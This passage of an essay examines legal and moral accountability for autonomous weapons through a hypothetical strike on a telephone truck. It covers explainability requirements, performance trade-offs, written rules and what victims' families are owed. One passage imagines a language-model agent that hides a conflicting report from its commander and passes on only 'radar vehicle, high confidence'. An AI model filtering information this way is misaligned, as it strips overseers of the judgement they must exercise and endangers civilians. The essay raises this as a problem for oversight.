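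Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military can solve the problem within its chain of command, which already distributes responsibility among many people. Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, also expects people to share responsibility for what these machines do, as they always have in war, but with greater duties of foresight and competence. This fits the telephone truck example quite well, since one person answers for the training images, another for the tests and a third for the choice of area. But Sparrow could respond that if each person's failing is small, each might receive only a reprimand, which is an inadequate response to a death.

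Sparrow's argument also seems to prove too much. If a human pilot had honestly mistaken the mast for a radar, he would be no guiltier than the commander, and we don't usually conclude that armies must give up pilots. The argument is stronger for a machine whose aims come from neither its designers nor its users. The symbolic planner is nothing like that, but a learned planner that has come to prefer parked vehicles without anyone intending it is somewhat closer. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper in the same journal as Sparrow's, goes further and contends that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

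A general could also agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the aircraft does. The driver's family would then have someone to hold responsible, and might receive compensation and see him resign. But a criminal court would still need proof of the general's intent and knowledge, so his promise would not fill the gap that Sparrow describes.

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) concludes that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability, and the organization warned that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability. Harvard Law School, whose human rights clinic co-published the report, says the consequences include no deterrence of future crimes and no retribution for victims.

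Without the warning, the driver's family would have trouble. A prosecutor could not prove intent, and an American contractor might be protected from liability because the government had approved its design. The state would remain responsible, but only states can bring cases at the International Court of Justice, so the family would need its own government to bring the claim.

Defenders of existing law can correctly say that it doesn't guarantee accountability for any weapon, including artillery, and that it can hold a commander responsible for ignoring a warning. But the size of the accountability gap then depends on how many warnings people write and deliver, so an army that never looks for faults in its weapons will have fewer people to punish. Human Rights Watch's strongest point is that present law gives armies too little reason to look for those faults.

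### A legal duty to be able to explain

The campaign organisation Article 36, named after the treaty provision on weapon reviews, argues in *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* for a legal requirement of "explicability", meaning roughly that people can understand and explain how a system works. The requirement would prohibit some types of system, give weapon reviewers something definite to examine, and help courts judge the use of systems that remain legal.

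The organisation's best argument is that governments have already imposed duties of this kind on civilian automated data processing, both as a requirement for the system and as part of the response to people it harms. It would be strange if the family of someone killed by an aircraft had a weaker claim to an explanation than someone harmed by data processing. The requirement would also give armies less reason to remain ignorant of how their weapons work, because they could no longer defend a weapon by saying that nobody understands it.

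Wood has two good reasons for caution. First, a state could meet a badly written explainability requirement with uninformative explanations. He cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's example of two heat maps of a dog photograph that look remarkably similar, although one supposedly shows why the dog is a Siberian husky and the other why it is a transverse flute. Officials might accept such a weapon as explainable and deploy it with too little training. Second, an aircraft that flies unsupervised has nobody to read its explanations during the flight.

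Wood would prefer that people train for a long time with one particular system, as handlers do with combat dogs. An animal psychologist may know more about why dogs behave as they do, but handlers are better at predicting what their own dogs will do. Wood can distinguish six types of sniffing in his dog, Buddy, and doubts he could teach a stranger to tell them apart by describing them. He thinks USS Vincennes shot down an airliner because the crew worked badly with the ship's system and with other units, not because the system wasn't explainable enough.

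The comparison with dogs works less well for munitions. A handler spends years with one animal, while a commander may launch a particular munition only once. An update can also change every aircraft in a fleet overnight. Scherer argues that a soldier trained on one howitzer can use any other of the same model, but if a weapon keeps learning in the field, he would also have to know what that particular unit had learned.

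Wood's doubts don't extend to troubleshooting, which is much like the work of the investigator of the telephone truck. Article 36's proposal would help her and the weapon reviewer most. The two positions are therefore easier to combine than they first appear, as long as the law requires explanations that hold up when tested and does not treat them as a substitute for training.

### Performance against explainability

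Making a system easier to explain can make it worse at its job. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, approach this problem through foreseeability, because most duties before an attack concern what people can expect. They think a commander needs a reasonable idea of how the weapon will behave in the conditions he faces, but shouldn't have to trace an algorithm while lives are at risk. They want designers and reviewers to work out the weapon's likely behavior earlier and pass it on. Kwik and Van Engers think the Patriot system attacked friendly aircraft in 2003 partly because its designers had paid too little attention to finding weaknesses, so the crews never heard about them.

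Kwik and Van Engers note that IHL does not demand perfect accuracy. They conclude, more cautiously than the ICRC, that a state arguably cannot use a fully opaque weapon and still comply with all its obligations. In a later paper, *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), they read IHL as requiring a minimum level of both, with performance taking priority once a weapon has reached the two minimums.

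Suppose an army can choose between a classifier that misidentifies 1 per cent of civilian trucks and a more readable one that misidentifies 3 per cent. In an area with 40 civilian trucks, the first would misidentify an average of 0.4 trucks and the second 1.2. If both meet the minimum for explainability, the army should buy the first, even though its decisions will be harder to investigate. This seems right because civilians would presumably prefer a lower risk of being attacked to a clearer explanation afterwards.

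However, the guideline leaves open how much explainability is enough, and most disputes will be about that. The comparison also assumes the error rates are accurate. If testers measured the first classifier's 1 per cent error rate without telephone masts present, its real rate in some areas may be well above 3 per cent. An explanation is one way to discover this before somebody dies. Some of an opaque system's apparent performance lead may therefore disappear once people understand what it responds to.

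### Should the law require written rules?

States could require that a weapon's limits be written down as rules, instead of asking for explanations of learned behaviour. Schieman makes perhaps the best argument for this in *LAWS and the Law* (2024), although he doesn't propose such a requirement. A machine trained on examples of lawful attacks, with no explicit representation of the law, would not learn that deliberately targeting civilians is always illegal, but at best something very similar. Schieman sees a vast moral difference between a rule that forbids targeting civilians and one that forbids it only when other things are equal, and nobody can be confident which one an opaque system has learned.

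Tests can reduce doubt about whether a weapon will choose lawfully, but they can't remove it, because even 10,000 trials without an unlawful choice could miss a rare situation in which the weapon would always choose unlawfully. If the weapon follows a written rule, an engineer can check that the rule has no exceptions.

A written rule holds without exception only for the facts in the planner's list, so a rule against striking civilian objects would not have saved the driver. Written rules are more useful for things the machine can measure reliably, such as whether the aircraft is inside the permitted area or has taken a second look.

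Schieman also shows that little of the law can be written this way. One paragraph of Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air, and its effect depends almost entirely on what "reasonable" means. Other rules make sense only alongside further law. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination, which a programmer working from the text alone would be unlikely to guess.

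Schieman takes seriously the further objection that if a learned machine killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, it wouldn't matter whether it followed the law or merely behaved as though it did. Part of his answer is that someone follows a rule only if accepting the rule explains what they do, and that intent matters in criminal law as well as conduct. This isn't convincing for weapons, because the relevant intent is that of the people who use the machine, and a planner with written rules has no more intent than one without them.

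His better answer is that he doubts learned systems can cope with situations unlike their training, but this is an empirical claim and some evidence has since gone against it. Language models now solve planning problems in which researchers have replaced the names with random strings, although this is very different from recognising an unfamiliar truck through smoke.

The most defensible requirement would probably cover a few limits that the machine can check and leave recognition to learned components. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, outlines a hypothetical targeting system that combines learned components with explicit knowledge and is built around IHL from the start. In the truck case, a written requirement for two looks, each with a new score, would have prevented the strike whichever planner the aircraft used.

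### Investigating people instead of machines

Some writers think the focus on the planner is misplaced. Conroy (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes these weapons as extensions of human will, and says that commanders must know enough about how and why a weapon works to be responsible for deploying it. She argues that people meticulously planned some of the most shocking harms to civilians that AI has enabled in current conflicts, and that the AI did exactly what they asked. In such cases, a long inquiry into the software could distract investigators from the orders people gave.

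The telephone truck example largely supports her view. The warning changed almost every finding about the commander and the state, while replacing one planner with the other mainly changed the evidence.

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, identifies agents built on language models as systems for which this approach may fail. Armies are increasingly interested in these agents, which can decide what information to collect and how to interpret conflicting reports. Suppose an agent receives one report of a radar vehicle on the road and another of telephone engineers working there. It decides that the first is more reliable and shows the commander only the words "radar vehicle, high confidence". The commander still decides whether to launch, but the agent has already decided which report to believe, and that question needed his judgement.

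An inquiry that looked only at his decision would find that he acted sensibly on what he saw. The investigator would have to examine the agent to learn what it had left out. Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justifiably use some of these agents to combine intelligence or manage battles in lethal contexts, now or in the foreseeable future. She accepts that the extent of such use is unclear.

### Can a known error rate replace a reason?

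The writers disagree most directly about whether good statistics are enough to justify launching a weapon. Wood thinks a soldier who can reliably predict a simple weapon's behaviour does not need to explain it. The United States took a similar position in the UN talks, while the ICRC's objection to blind firing suggests that prediction alone is not enough.

Knowing the reason for a classifier's decisions can help the commander recognise that an area does not resemble the tests. After 300 trials without a mistake, the commander would have no cause to worry about telephone engineers unless told that the classifier responds to masts.

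Researchers could test how much this matters by giving 50 officers a classifier's test results and another 50 the same results with an explanation of what the classifier responds to. Each officer would predict how often the classifier will err in ten new areas, and the researchers would compare the predictions with simulated flights. If both groups predicted equally well, that would strongly support Wood's position. The experiment should include faults that the explanation does not mention, because an incomplete explanation might make officers overconfident.

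A court could also rule that a launch was lawful because the commander relied on sound statistics, even though nobody could explain the individual scores. But the ruling might not determine how armies behave. Nasu (2025) describes, in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, a growing difference between how forces apply the law during operations and how courts apply it afterwards, for prosecution and reparation. A treaty clause specifying what a commander must understand before a launch would probably affect both forces and courts more than a ruling would.

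### Does opacity excuse the person who launched the weapon?

A commander might say that he could not have foreseen the strike because nobody understands the classifier. Kwik and Van Engers worry that this defence could work, and that opacity would then protect users and designers by keeping them ignorant. The Asser Institute (2024), summarising their later work, also says that an error by an unexplainable system could count as unforeseeable.

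They draw on an American case, *US v. Coscia*, in which a trader used an algorithm to manipulate the market with false orders. An appeals court upheld a finding of intent in 2017, relying heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program designed to do this. If he had asked only for a program that made as much money as possible, and it had learned to place false orders by itself, that evidence would not have existed. A commander who asks for an aircraft that destroys radars is in a similar position to a trader who asks only for profit.

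Another of their examples suggests the opposite conclusion. In 2007 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated the M-87 Orkan, a rocket fired at Zagreb, as an indiscriminate weapon because its users could not direct it at specific targets there. If opacity were a complete excuse, the law would treat a commander who launched an aircraft without asking how often it was wrong more leniently than one who fired a rocket he knew to be inaccurate, which is hard to justify.

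A sensible answer would depend on what the commander could have found out. The commander who received no warning relied on formal tests and had no reason to doubt them, so the classifier's opacity supports his defence. If the army had done no relevant tests, his ignorance would be evidence that he failed to take precautions. It is less clear whether it could also make him criminally liable, because ICC judges would have to decide whether deliberately avoiding information about a weapon can count as knowledge under Article 30. The best evidence that he avoided it deliberately would be a message in which he turned down a briefing, or a request for tests that he refused to fund.

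### What the driver's family is owed

If nobody warned the commander, the investigation may end with no one to prosecute. The state could offer the family compensation and say nothing more. It might fear that an explanation would help them sue, or would teach the enemy how to fool the classifier. IHL also doesn't clearly give individuals a right to be told why an attack happened.

Article 36's civilian comparison supports the opposite conclusion, because a duty to explain harm need not depend on anyone's guilt. An explanation also has a practical use, because other telephone engineers are still working in the area and need to know that their masts can attract an attack. Keeping the fault secret from the enemy would put those engineers in danger.

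The family would want to know what the aircraft mistook the truck for, whether anyone knew that this could happen, why it did not look again, and what the army has changed. They would not need the classifier's parameters. With the symbolic planner, the state could explain why the aircraft did not look again by showing them the list of preconditions. With the learned planner, it could report that the planner scored striking slightly higher than looking again, and that a higher penalty in training would probably have changed this. With either planner, the state might be unable to say for certain why training made the classifier respond to masts, and it should admit that.

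Human rights courts are the most likely to rule on this. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights considered a complaint by Abdul Hanan, an Afghan whose two sons died in a 2009 air strike near Kunduz that a German colonel had ordered. The judges held that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths and had done so adequately, although prosecutors charged nobody. Lawyers still argue about how far the court's authority extends to fighting abroad. The colonel could explain his own decision, but in a similar case about the invented aircraft, the judges would have to decide whether an investigation can be adequate when it finds nobody guilty and cannot fully explain why the aircraft struck.
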